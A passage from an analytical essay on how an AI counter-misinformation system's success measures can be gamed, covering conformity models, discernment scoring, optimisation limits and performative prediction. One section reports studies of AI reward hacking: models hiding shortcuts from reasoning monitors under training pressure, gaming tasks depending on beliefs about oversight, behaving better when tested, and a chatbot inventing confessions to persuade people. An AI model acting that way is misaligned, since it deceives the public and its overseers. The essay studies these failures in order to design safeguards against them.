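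Citations in AI search are already somewhat concentrated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found a Gini index of 0.68 across four AI search services, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, where 0 means every site receives equally many citations and 1 means a single site receives them all. Ordinary web search is also uneven, and the AI services may be broader in one respect. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that most of the AI services it examined cited less popular sites than ordinary search results did, and that fewer than half of the links in one service's answers appeared among the top ten ordinary results.

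AI search therefore does not have to narrow what people read. But those services were not instructed to raise the average grade of their sources, and an operator who added that instruction would steer them away from the obscure sites that made their results broader.

### A thousand people and one source

Some narrowing of opinion may be acceptable if the shared source is more accurate than the people who follow it, but it can also make the majority less reliable. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. About 600 will be right, with a standard deviation of 15 or 16. The majority fails only if 500 or fewer are right, which happens about once in ten billion tries. This is an example of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published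 in 1785.

Now suppose that everyone instead adopts the answer of one source that is right 90% of the time.

| | Everyone judges independently | Everyone follows the source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person is right | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that the majority is right | almost 100% | 90% |
| People who are right when the source is wrong | about 600 | 0 |
| People who disagree with the source, on average | 42% | 0% |

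Each person gains a great deal by following the source, but the group as a whole loses, because on ten questions out of a hundred all 1,000 people are wrong together and nobody is left who could point out the mistake. The last row shows the error rate the agency would see if it treated disagreement with the source as error. That rate falls from 42% to zero, partly because the system has persuaded the 600 people who were right whenever the source was wrong.

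The majority becomes vulnerable long before everyone follows the source. If 100 people follow it, about 540 will still be right when it is wrong. Once more than about 166 follow it, the majority will usually be wrong whenever the source is. So a system that got only a sixth of this public to follow the source could make the majority almost as fallible as the source.

The example overstates the case for independent judgment in two ways. Real people's errors are never fully independent, because people grow up with the same assumptions and read one another's posts. The result also reverses if the average person does worse than chance. If each person were right 40% of the time, the independent majority would almost never be right, and people would do far better by following the source. This is probably true of many technical questions, such as a drug's safe dose, which few people should work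 out for themselves.

An experiment with real people suggests that the distribution of influence affects whether a group moves towards the truth. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a 2017 study by Becker, Brackbill and Centola in which people revised their estimates after seeing those of others. Estimates became more alike whatever the pattern of connections. They converged towards the truth in decentralised groups, because the most accurate people were the least easily swayed, but away from it in centralised groups, where a few people had most of the influence.

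*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* also reports a similar pattern in biomedicine. Claims about how drugs affect genes were much less likely to replicate when they came from centralised research communities, whose experiments were not really independent of one another.

### Zollman's models of early agreement

The 1,000 people each answered only once, but in science and journalism, what people believe also affects what they investigate next. A shared mistake can therefore prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would correct it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in two papers, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010).

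Zollman's scientists work much like the doctors in the simulation by Ball and colleagues, using whichever of two methods they think is better and sharing the results. A run of unlucky results can lead everyone to abandon a method permanently, because once nobody uses it, there are no new results to change their minds. This can happen even when everyone is honest, as it did in a few of Ball's simulations.

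Suppose a new drug works 51% of the time, but ten doctors know only that the figure is either 51% or 49%. Each treats ten patients. If they pool all 100 results, there is a 38% chance that fewer than half the patients recover, in which case all ten doctors wrongly drop the drug. If they work in five separate pairs, each pair has about the same chance of being misled by its 20 patients, but the chance that all five are misled is less than 1%. The pairs that aren't misled keep testing the drug, and their later results can correct the others.

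In the 2007 paper, scientists who could each see only two neighbours' results reached the truth more often than scientists who could see everyone's, but took longer. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), a paper on how a large astronomy project should organise itself, cites several later models with the same trade-off.

Zollman's 2010 paper argues that disagreement should last long enough for each theory to be tested properly, then give way to agreement. As quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman writes that a community can preserve variety either by limiting the information people receive or by starting them with extreme opinions. Doing both makes the disagreement too stable and produces worse results than doing either alone.

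The paper uses stomach ulcers as its historical example. In the mid-twentieth century, medical researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. They returned to it in the 1980s, when it proved correct for most cases.

Later work suggests the effect is less general than it first seemed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the model's settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that restricting communication helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the community was small, each experiment produced little data, or the two options were nearly equal. On easier problems, well-connected communities were about as reliable as less connected ones, and faster.

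*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran 10,000 simulations for each of several networks and found no wrong consensus in the well-connected ones, a result it attributes to their size. The networks that did badly had split into unconnected parts, and some small groups began with the wrong belief and never heard from anyone who could correct it. Isolation can therefore keep people wrong, just as early agreement can.

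These results do not rule out the danger in a large national public, because the effect in the model depends on how many people gather evidence. If 50 million readers all rely on the same five newsrooms, the community that investigates a question may have only five members. Public controversies also tend to involve hard problems with thin evidence, the conditions in which Zollman's effect still appears. This is an argument by analogy, and no one has shown that a trust score locked a real public into an error in this way.

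A target that punishes disagreement adds a pressure to conform that was absent from Zollman's original model, in which scientists followed only the evidence they had. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models people who also want to match their neighbours, and finds that this generally makes them less likely to choose the better option. It finds exceptions, such as when conformity happens to keep a rejected option in use for longer, but treats them as special cases.

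Uniformity also does more harm when the right answer changes. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) found that the best arrangement was a set of tightly knit groups with only occasional contact between them. Members of each group agreed with one another, but practices varied between groups, so when circumstances changed, some group was already using an approach that suited the new conditions. Advice about a new virus can change several times in a year, and a public that had learned to follow a single source would depend on that source to notice when the advice needed to change.

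### Language models and the range of arguments

A counter-influence system that wrote most of its own answers could narrow debate even if its sources were perfectly balanced, because language models tend to make the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility, a view taken by two of the nine human writers.

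Asking the models for varied answers helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The five models together produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. A new and correct objection usually starts with one person, so an agency would least want to lose the arguments in this second group.

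The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the *Times* invited its contributors, and an editor planning a debate is likely to look for people who disagree. A random group of readers might repeat one another far more. Still, a person who wanted to know the range of arguments on a question would have learned more from the nine writers than from the five models.

People who write with a model's help may drift toward neutral positions. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who let it write much of the essay than among those without a chatbot. Essays by people who used it only for information or advice were about as varied as those written without one.

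The heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. A second part of the study avoids this problem by having three models use an expert's comments to revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had made small changes in different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction.

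Even when asked to correct grammar, the model could alter the writer's argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. The model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

A trust poll would probably not reveal any of this. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less like their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the control group. Kim and colleagues also found that evaluators designed to reflect human preferences favoured common arguments and model-written essays. A system trained on approval could therefore narrow the range of arguments while its ratings improved.

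These experiments measured what people and models wrote, but someone may write a neutral essay and still hold a firm opinion. The study of policy discussions found no significant difference between chatbots in how often people changed their minds, and it did not test whether people's opinions became more alike. No one has measured the long-term effects on the range of public opinion.

### When agreement is a success

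Defenders of a counter-influence system can fairly reply that it is meant to produce agreement. If 95% of people come to accept that bleach does not cure COVID-19, opinion has become more uniform and the public is better off. Nobody benefits from keeping that question open. If a measure rewarded disagreement for its own sake, a new hoax that divided opinion would improve the score.

The amount of agreement on a claim therefore can't show whether that agreement is healthy. If the share of people who accept a claim rises from 70% to 95%, the chance that two people chosen at random disagree about it falls from 42% to under 10%. The drop would be the same whether the claim was a well-established fact or a guess from a top-rated newspaper.

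One way to tell whether people are following the evidence or the source is to compare questions the evidence has settled with questions it hasn't. A system that informs people should produce agreement on the settled questions and leave a range of views, or many people who say they are unsure, on the open ones. If opinion narrows equally on both, people are probably following the source. Opinions about what to do should also stay more varied than beliefs about the facts, since two people can agree on how well a vaccine works and disagree about whether an employer should require it.

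How people respond when a trusted source makes a mistake can also help show whether their agreement rests on evidence. If it does, some of them should notice the mistake and object before the source corrects it, and the objection should spread if it is sound. If they all change their minds only on the day the correction appears, their earlier agreement added no evidence beyond the source's own claim. The agency could check this against past errors by looking at who objected and how long the objection took to reach others.

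If the agency's system had persuaded 95% of the public by February 2021 that the virus behind COVID-19 could not have come from a laboratory, trust in official sources might have been high, and almost everyone would have agreed with the best-rated outlets. But that same month the head of the World Health Organization said that every hypothesis remained open, so a well-informed public would have been much less sure.

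## Better targets and how they can be gamed in turn

An agency that wanted to avoid these failures would probably start by adding questions about true claims to its survey. These questions cost little, and they would have shown that people in the first year distrusted true claims as well as false ones.

### Asking about true claims

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, compare two ways of testing an intervention. In one, people rate only false items, and the intervention succeeds if the ratings fall. In the other, people rate a mixture of true and false items, and researchers calculate:

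discernment = mean rating of true items − mean rating of false items

Guay and colleagues recommend testing interventions on a mixture of true and false items. Testing only false items implies that it doesn't matter whether people believe true ones, yet someone who rejects an accurate report about a vaccine often ends up with a false belief about it. In their reanalysis of seven studies, some interventions significantly lowered ratings of false items but lowered ratings of true items equally, so discernment, the gap between the two, did not change.

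However, discernment is the difference between two rates, belief in true claims and belief in false ones, so very different publics can have the same score. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that a person who believes everything and a person who believes nothing can get identical scores. Guay and colleagues show that two interventions can improve discernment equally even if one raises belief in both true and false claims and the other lowers it. The table applies this to the public in the earlier illustration, which accepts 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones. It again assumes that 5% of the items people see are false.

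| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discernment | Mistakes per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 39.5 |
| Belief in both rises | 75% | 35% | 40 points | 25.5 |
| Belief in both falls | 55% | 15% | 40 points | 43.5 |

Both interventions add 10 points of discernment, but the second leaves people making more mistakes than before. A system scored on discernment gets the same score for either, and would probably use the second if doubt were easier to spread than belief.

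The formula gives equal weight to the harm of believing a false item and the benefit of believing a true one. Guay and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that researchers who disagree choose other weights and register them before the experiment. Weighting each kind of item by how common it is would fix the problem in the table, but it results in essentially the same information score that Acerbi and colleagues used, which people can raise from 55.5 to 90 by believing everything they read.

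The choice of items matters as much as the weights. Suppose the agency adds an equal number of obvious items to its survey, such as the true claim that Paris is in France and the false claim that the moon landing happened last week. If people accept 95% of the obvious truths and 5% of the obvious falsehoods, measured discernment doubles from 30 points to 60, even though nobody has learned anything. The items can also distort the result more subtly. If the false ones are full of capital letters and the true ones are written in the sober style of a news agency, the system could teach people to judge by tone, which would help only until propagandists adopted the same style.

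### Two ways to score discernment

Psychologists also disagree about whether the difference between people's average ratings of true and false claims measures discernment. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, argue that a rating depends partly on how a person uses the scale. Higham gives the example of marking student essays. The average mark in Canada was about 70%, but in Britain 70% is a first-class mark. After moving to Britain, Higham re-marked a batch to bring the average down to about 62%, without thinking any less of the essays.

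The paper models people who rate headlines from 1 to 7 in three different ways but are equally good at telling true from false each time. When they use the whole scale, the average true headline scores 0.997 points above the average false one. When they are more cautious, the gap is 1.184. When they answer mostly 1 or 7, it is 2.180. An agency could therefore more than double its discernment score with a campaign urging people to give more definite answers.

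Higham and colleagues prefer the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the measure also used in the reanalysis of the inoculation games. It reflects how often people rank a true item above a false one. Because the AUC depends on the order of the ratings and not their size, it changed by only 0.019 across the three cases, while the difference score changed by 1.183. They describe the second change as more than 62 times as large, but this exaggerates the AUC's advantage, since the AUC normally runs from 0.5 to 1 and the difference score can run from 0 to 6. As a share of those ranges, the difference score changed about five times as much, which is still a serious fault.

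The AUC has the opposite weakness, because it does not change when people simply become more distrustful of true and false items alike. In the earlier illustration, the public that became more cautious but no better at telling true from false went from about 40 mistakes per 100 items to about 66. Its AUC would have stayed at about 0.71, while the simple difference would have dropped from 30 points to 21. An agency that replaced the simple difference with the AUC alone would measure ability better but lose its only warning of blanket distrust.

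So the agency needs at least two numbers. Guay and colleagues recommend calculating discernment and then looking separately at belief in true and false items. Gawronski and colleagues would report people's ability to tell true from false alongside their general threshold for belief. They add a third factor, myside bias, which is a lower threshold for claims that suit one's existing views. In the American study they describe, Democrats and Republicans were good at telling true political claims from false ones but still showed a strong myside bias. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) organises a research programme around the same three factors. To measure the bias, the agency would need both true and false claims that favour each side. Otherwise its system could improve the average by making one party's supporters doubt the other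 party's false claims more than its true ones, while they went on believing whatever suited them.

This dispute affects published results as well as hypothetical agencies. One trial of *Bad News* that Higham and colleagues discuss used seven fake posts and only two true ones, so all its findings about true news depended on two posts. Altay and Pfänder have set out to compare interventions again across many studies, using signal detection theory.

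### Putting a price on several harms

Even a perfect measure of discernment would miss a wrongly deleted post. The agency could add that to its score, along with a charge for true claims that people stop believing:

S = F − r × T − m × R

F is the fall in belief in false claims and T is the fall in belief in true ones, both in percentage points. R is the percentage of legitimate posts that the system removes. The weights r and m are the numbers of points of F the agency would give up to avoid one point of each harm.

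The next table gives invented results for three strategies, and their scores as the agency adds each weight.

| Strategy | F | T | R | Score with r = 0, m = 0 | Score with r = 1, m = 0 | Score with r = 1, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings | 15 | 25 | 0 | 15 | −10 | −10 |
| Aggressive removal | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Corrections with evidence | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

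With no penalty for side effects, the system issues warnings that spread distrust. If only lost belief in true claims is penalized, it deletes posts instead. It chooses honest corrections only when both harms are penalized heavily enough. Warnings score better than corrections whenever r, the penalty for lost belief in true claims, is below 0.36, and removal scores better than corrections whenever m, the penalty for removing posts, is below 0.4. Whoever sets r and m therefore decides what the system does to the public, and that person may be an engineer who regards them as technical settings.

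Choosing r is difficult. If wrongly rejecting a true item were as harmful as wrongly accepting a false one, and 5% of items were false, r would have to be 19. A survey of 1,000 people measures belief in a single true claim to within about 3 points. Multiplied by 19, that becomes an error of about 57 points in the score, far more than the 6 points that honest corrections add, so the system would select strategies that scored well by chance. Asking about many true claims reduces the error but makes the survey longer and more expensive.

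The agency could set a limit instead of a penalty, and reject any strategy that lowers belief in true claims by more than 2 points. This is easier to explain to a parliament. However, a system pushed to keep reducing belief in misinformation would tend to use the full 2 points. If the agency measured each quarter against the one before, belief in true claims could fall by 8 points a year without breaking the rule, so the agency would have to compare each quarter with a fixed starting point.

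Some harms are hard to include in any score. In *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) imagine a source that is accurate 90% of the time and spreads falsehoods about a minority group the other 10%. Raising trust in it would increase the share of true beliefs but might lead to violence. They also suggest that Democrats who became better at spotting Republican misinformation, or Republicans who became better at spotting Democratic misinformation, might think less of the other side. A score that counted only beliefs would record both as successes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies here too, since adding terms to a score protects only what those terms cover.

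Tay and colleagues want evaluators to look for such side effects, including delayed ones, and warn that forceful measures against fairly harmless misinformation may do more harm than good. This is a reason to weight claims by how harmful they are, so that a system gets less reward for reducing belief in a rumour about a celebrity's marriage than in one about drinking bleach.

### Punishing bad methods

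Rewarding or penalizing a chatbot for outcomes doesn't stop it from inventing evidence when invented evidence works. Penalizing the methods themselves can at least partly prevent this, as Wei and colleagues found with their courtroom prosecutors. But such penalties can also teach a model to keep using a bad method and stop mentioning it.

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on that reasoning, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking (shortcuts that earn reward in ways the designers didn't want) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.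 A monitor that searched for those words would have shown a large improvement.

But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the real number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become about 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause.

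This was one small run, and the figures don't all measure the same thing. A model that mentions a shortcut once instead of three times lowers the word count without hiding anything, which may be why the words declined so much more than open shortcuts seem to have. Still, the silent share, the figure that matters to a supervisor, more than tripled.

The agency should therefore penalise only what its chatbot sends. An invented confession sent to a member of the public should lower the chatbot's score, but if the chatbot writes in its private reasoning that a confession would persuade this person, the agency should keep that as evidence but not score it. Penalising messages still has a milder form of the same weakness. When an auditor catches invented facts, true but misleading ones become a relatively better way to score, such as reporting a real doctor's death without the cause. The agency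 could write a rule against those too, but misleading emphasis is much harder to define than invention.

Better models may need fewer penalties. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That should help prevent chatbots from inventing confessions, which a well-trained model can recognise as cheating. It helps less with general warnings. A message saying that anyone can fake a photograph is true, breaks no rule and lowers the belief rate, so a model could keep sending it in good faith.

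### Tests the system can't see

If the system has access to the true claims in the survey, it can teach people those claims and spread distrust about everything else. The usual remedy is to keep the test hidden. The agency would give the system some claims to work on, and each month an independent pollster would draw others from a much larger pool. In the chatbot experiment by Rani and colleagues, accuracy rose on the items people had discussed with the chatbot but declined over the month on items they hadn't, so a survey of only the discussed items would have missed the decline.

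A hidden list of only false claims would not work as a test, because a system that makes people more distrustful in general also lowers their belief in claims it has never seen. The list also needs true claims of similar difficulty, and some claims that were unsettled when the pollster wrote the question. The best answer for the unsettled claims is "Not Sure", and a system should lose points for pushing people towards either side.

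Keeping the claims secret also helps less each time the agency uses them to choose between versions of its system. Suppose the agency builds 100 equally good versions, tests each on the hidden claims, and keeps the one that scores best. If the survey's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score about 5 points above average by luck alone. If the agency then develops 100 variants of the winner and tests them on the same claims, it is optimizing against the hidden test just as it did against the public one. The pollster has to reserve some claims for a single final check and then discard them.

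Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Why do models task game*, which studied several current models, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that came to give more weight to hints about what would earn reward than to direct instructions during reinforcement learning. Neither study involved misinformation, but they suggest that a small leak about the hidden claims could affect a chatbot's behavior more than a page of instructions about honesty, and that an auditor who poses as a member of the public may see better behavior than real users do. Auditors would learn more by drawing conversations at random from the real logs.

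Auditors should sample removed posts in the same way and judge them without seeing the classifier's decision. They also need permission to disagree with the agency's list of flagged claims. An auditor who checks only whether each removed post matched a claim on the list would approve every removal based on the five true claims it includes, just as Facebook's removals in the spring of 2021 would have counted as correct in a precision figure.

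The system also shouldn't know the date of the survey, because it could send its messages the day before. The pollster should therefore choose dates at random and interview people weeks after the messages reached them. The pollster should also pick the respondents after the messages have gone out, because a system that could identify them might treat them better than everyone else. Some randomly chosen towns or users should get no messages, to show what would have happened anyway.

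This is expensive. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change in a belief that 30% of people hold requires about 8,000 people in each group, while NewsGuard's index uses 1,000 a month. The comparison also weakens as people who received messages talk to people who didn't. A learning system that gets its reward two months late improves slowly, so its operators will be tempted to train it on quick surveys and keep the slow ones for the annual report. That might be an acceptable compromise if a bad annual result could stop the system.

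### Holding the system back

All these repairs improve the target. Operators can also accept that the target is flawed and limit how hard the system pursues it.

Karwowski and colleagues, whose simulations showed the true reward falling in 19.3% of cases, also worked out when to stop training to be sure of avoiding the fall. Their rule needs an angle, θ (theta), which is the furthest apart that the operators think the proxy and the true reward could be. At 0° the two rank every way of behaving identically, and at 90° they are unrelated. Training stops when:

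gain in proxy / change in behaviour < sin(θ) × the largest gain possible per unit of change

As training goes on, the proxy improves less with each change in behaviour. If θ is 30°, training stops once the rate of improvement drops below half of its maximum. If the operators trust the proxy more and set θ at 10°, training can continue until the rate is about 17% of the maximum.

In the simulations, Karwowski and colleagues found that this prevented the fall every time, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the simulated world. About four cases in five would not have shown a fall anyway, so the caution was usually unnecessary, although nobody could have known beforehand in which cases. The bigger problem is that if the real angle θ is larger than the operators believe, the rule may in the worst case protect them no better than having no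 rule. They can estimate θ if they have an expensive way to judge the true goal, such as a panel of experts, but the agency would have to do this for public judgment as a whole.

A rougher method is to watch an independent measure and stop training when it starts to fall. This would have helped with the legal model whose test accuracy dropped early in training while its reward rose. The method works only if the measurements are frequent enough. A system that updates daily but is checked by an independent survey only once a quarter can go 90 updates past the best stopping point before anyone notices.

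Another approach is to keep the system close to a baseline that people already trust, such as a chatbot that has answered health questions for a year without trouble. Developers usually do this by subtracting a penalty that grows as the new system's outputs become less like the old one's. With the standard penalty, full optimization makes the probability of each output proportional to:

old probability × e^(score / β)

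The constant β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Take the chatbot that earned 40 points for an honest explanation and 70 for an invented confession, and suppose the baseline invents a confession in 100 of every million conversations and otherwise explains honestly. The optimized chatbot invents one in about 39,000 of every million conversations with β at 5, and in about 2,000 with β at 10. But the stronger penalty also limits honest improvement. If one honest explanation scores 5 points more than another, optimization multiplies its likelihood relative to the other by only 1.6 with β at 10, compared with 2.7 with β at 5.

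Penalizing a chatbot for moving away from a trusted baseline may also make its written reasoning misleading. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* mentions a result from the UK's AI Security Institute, which trained open models on programming tasks and found that such penalties led to written reasoning that was not faithful to what the models did. If that holds more widely, a chatbot's written reasoning could still resemble the baseline's after its behavior had changed.

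Quantilization, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, sets a firmer limit. The operators rank the actions the baseline might choose by score, and the system picks at random from the top 10%, in proportion to how often the baseline would choose each one. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline. The invented confession would appear at most 1,000 times in a million conversations, however high its score. If the baseline does little harm, the new system does at most ten times as much.

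In return, the agency gives up the very best messages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random message from the top 10% is about 1.75 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 better. The agency would get a little over half of the apparent gain, though some of the gain it gave up would have been luck.

The limit also applies to only one choice at a time. A system that picked ten messages in a row this way could make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely, so the operators would have to rank whole campaigns. The guarantee also depends on the baseline. Quantilization works well against rare disasters, such as an invented confession, but general warnings aren't rare. If they made up 30% of the baseline's messages and scored best, the top 10% could consist entirely of them. This is a serious weakness for the agency, because the harm that ordinary,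 well-meant messages are most likely to cause is blanket distrust.

### Giving up the belief target

The agency could also stop trying to change people's beliefs. Its system would answer people who asked a question, show the sources, and explain where experts disagree. Auditors would grade whether the answers were accurate and the sources supported them. The system would get no credit for changing minds, so distrust, pressure and invented confessions would not raise its score. Someone who asked about one of the five true claims on the list would see the evidence for it.

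Operators can still choose a bad score for such a system. Counting satisfied users rewards flattery, and counting citations rewards long lists of links that few people open. A chatbot scored on accuracy can raise its share of correct statements by declining every hard question, including all those about a new virus, so auditors would also have to grade its refusals.

A question service might also do very little. In the experiments by Costello, Rabb and colleagues, a chatbot meant to change people's minds lowered belief by about 7 points, but a list of checked facts apparently lowered it by only about one. A question service would probably do better than a list because it can answer follow-up questions, but those experiments didn't test a chatbot with no position to argue.

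Most people also won't question a service that waits to be asked. Tay and colleagues note that corrections may fail to reach those most at risk, and waiting for questions makes this worse. If 10 million people watch a false video and one in 200 asks about it, the service reaches 50,000 of them. The organisers of the campaign behind the video can still buy accounts, copy a newspaper's website and post again the next day. A government that wants to disrupt hostile operations may see offering to answer questions as giving up.

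Part of the answer is to give the campaign to a separate system that targets fake accounts and cloned websites. These are deceptive whatever they say, so a team can find and remove them, as Alliance4Europe wants the British centre to do, without deciding which beliefs the public should hold. The system's score would depend on the share of removed accounts that were fake, the speed of removal and the number missed. That score could also be gamed, for example by removing thousands of dormant spam accounts to improve the average. But the owner of a wrongly removed account can prove that they exist, which is much easier than proving that a country has become too distrustful.

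This division of labour does nothing about false claims that real people share sincerely, which may be most false claims. For most of these, an agency may be able to safely offer no more than an accurate answer that is easy to find. For a few, such as the claim that bleach cures a disease, waiting for people to ask is too slow and the case for removal is strong. An agency could keep a short list of such claims and let each entry expire after 30 days unless outside experts renewed it. Under that rule, Facebook's ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made would have come up for renewal on 10 March 2021, eleven weeks before the company dropped it.

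## Whether such a system could do lasting harm that nobody intended

An expiry date on each removable claim forces somebody to look at the claim again. The argument for severe harm is that such second looks could stop working, even if everyone who runs the system is honest. It has five premises:

1. The system is capable and reaches most of the public.
2. Its target omits things that matter, such as belief in true claims.
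3. Its actions change the people who judge it, meaning the public that answers the surveys and the experts who label claims.
4. Critics of the system can themselves look like sources of misinformation.
5. Rivals keep running influence campaigns, so the operators are unwilling to switch the system off.

If these are all true, the system could damage the public's judgment for years before anyone repaired it.

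The first two premises are enough for harm, as in the agency's first year. The harm lasts only if correction also fails. To correct an error, somebody has to detect it, tell other people about it and get the operators to act. Premise 3 would interfere with detection, premise 4 with telling people and premise 5 with getting the operators to act. A bad enough failure at any of these steps can keep the harm going, so the conclusion needs the first two premises and at least one of the others. Harm that the public can't see needs both premise 3 and premise 4, because people who can still hear critics may learn of an error that doesn't show up in the surveys.

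How likely lasting harm seems depends heavily on this structure. Suppose premises 1 and 2 each have an 80% chance of being true, the other three each have a 30% chance, and all five are independent. With these invented numbers, there is about a 2% chance that all five are true, a 6% chance that the first four are true, and a 42% chance that the first two and at least one other are true.

### How much influence the system would need

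No known system meets the first premise yet. Most current tools detect and label misinformation, and the measured effects of persuasion are modest when averaged over a whole country. Conversations with chatbots have lowered belief in conspiracy theories by roughly 7 to 25 points, but only among people who agreed to talk. If one adult in 20 had a conversation that lowered their belief by 10 points, the national average would fall by half a point.

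Misinformation often has small effects too. Jennifer Allen and David Rand write in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’* that outright false news is rare on social media and concentrated among a small minority of extreme users, and that studies find seeing it has little effect on political attitudes or behaviour. They think misleading coverage in major outlets and false statements by politicians do much more damage. A system aimed at fringe falsehoods might therefore do little good or harm.

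Small effects can add up if they last. If a system sends similar messages every week and each has the same effect, the total approaches:

effect of one week's messages / share of the effect that fades each week

Suppose each week of general warnings lowers belief in true claims by half a point. The total never exceeds half a point if the whole effect fades before the next week, but it approaches 5 points if only a tenth fades each week. The American experiment in which the effects of warnings disappeared within a week supports the lower figure, but its participants saw the warnings only once. This premise therefore depends more on how long the effects of repeated messages last than on the size of any single effect.

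The second premise is easier to accept, since even the repaired targets omit some harms, though light optimization pressure would limit the damage.

### When a system changes its own data

A tool that only detects can still affect the world if somebody acts on its output. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They judge a model by its average error on the data that appear once it is in use, which may differ from its training data.

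Their biased-coin example is easy to adapt to the agency. Suppose a model forecasts what share of people will reject a claim, and an app shows everyone the forecast. Without the forecast, 70% of people would reject a doubtful-looking claim. Each 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50% leads another 2.5% of people to reject it. Sound-looking claims are equally common. Without the forecast, 30% of people would reject one, and each 10 points by which the forecast falls below 50% leads another 2.5% of people to accept it.

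| Model | Forecast for a doubtful claim | Share who then reject it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone saw a forecast | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Lowest possible error | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Perdomo and colleagues call the model in the second row performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. An auditor would find its forecasts perfectly accurate, although the model itself caused 6.7 points of the rejection. The forecasts of the model in the last row are exaggerated but still have a lower error, because lopsided opinion is easier to predict.

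Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if the error measure is well behaved and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. If either condition fails, it may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that some researchers try to build algorithms that account for the change their own use will cause. That could backfire on the agency, since the model in the last row is the one that fully accounts for its own influence.

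Surveys may not reveal the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which predictions affect a sample, the whole population or both. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The agency would face a version of this if its regular survey panel learned to give approved answers while everyone else reacted against its campaign. The paper also finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

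Random assignment helps, but the agency has to compare people on the same questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes two chatbots that write emails. Both succeed at 90% of routine requests, but the better one succeeds at 70% of difficult requests, compared with 30% for the other. The better chatbot's first answers are so good that most users move on to difficult requests, so its success rate over two rounds is 81.1%, compared with 86.65% for the worse one, and a live trial would favour the worse one. An agency that scored its chatbot on successful conversations could reward it for keeping people on easy questions.

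### Incentives to change the audience

A system might cause these shifts by accident, but training can also favour them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news feed scored on how well it predicts clicks. The feed can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict. They call the second incentive hidden because an algorithm that optimises only the immediate result of each choice would normally not act on it.

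In one of their tests, a program could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. The team set it to maximize only its score in the current round, and with ordinary training it almost never gave up the half point. They then trained many copies together and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%. The programs now often gave up the half point, although the reward was the same as before. Copies that had done so in earlier rounds tended to score well and be kept. Q-learning, a common training method, produced the same behaviour in three of five runs without this selection.

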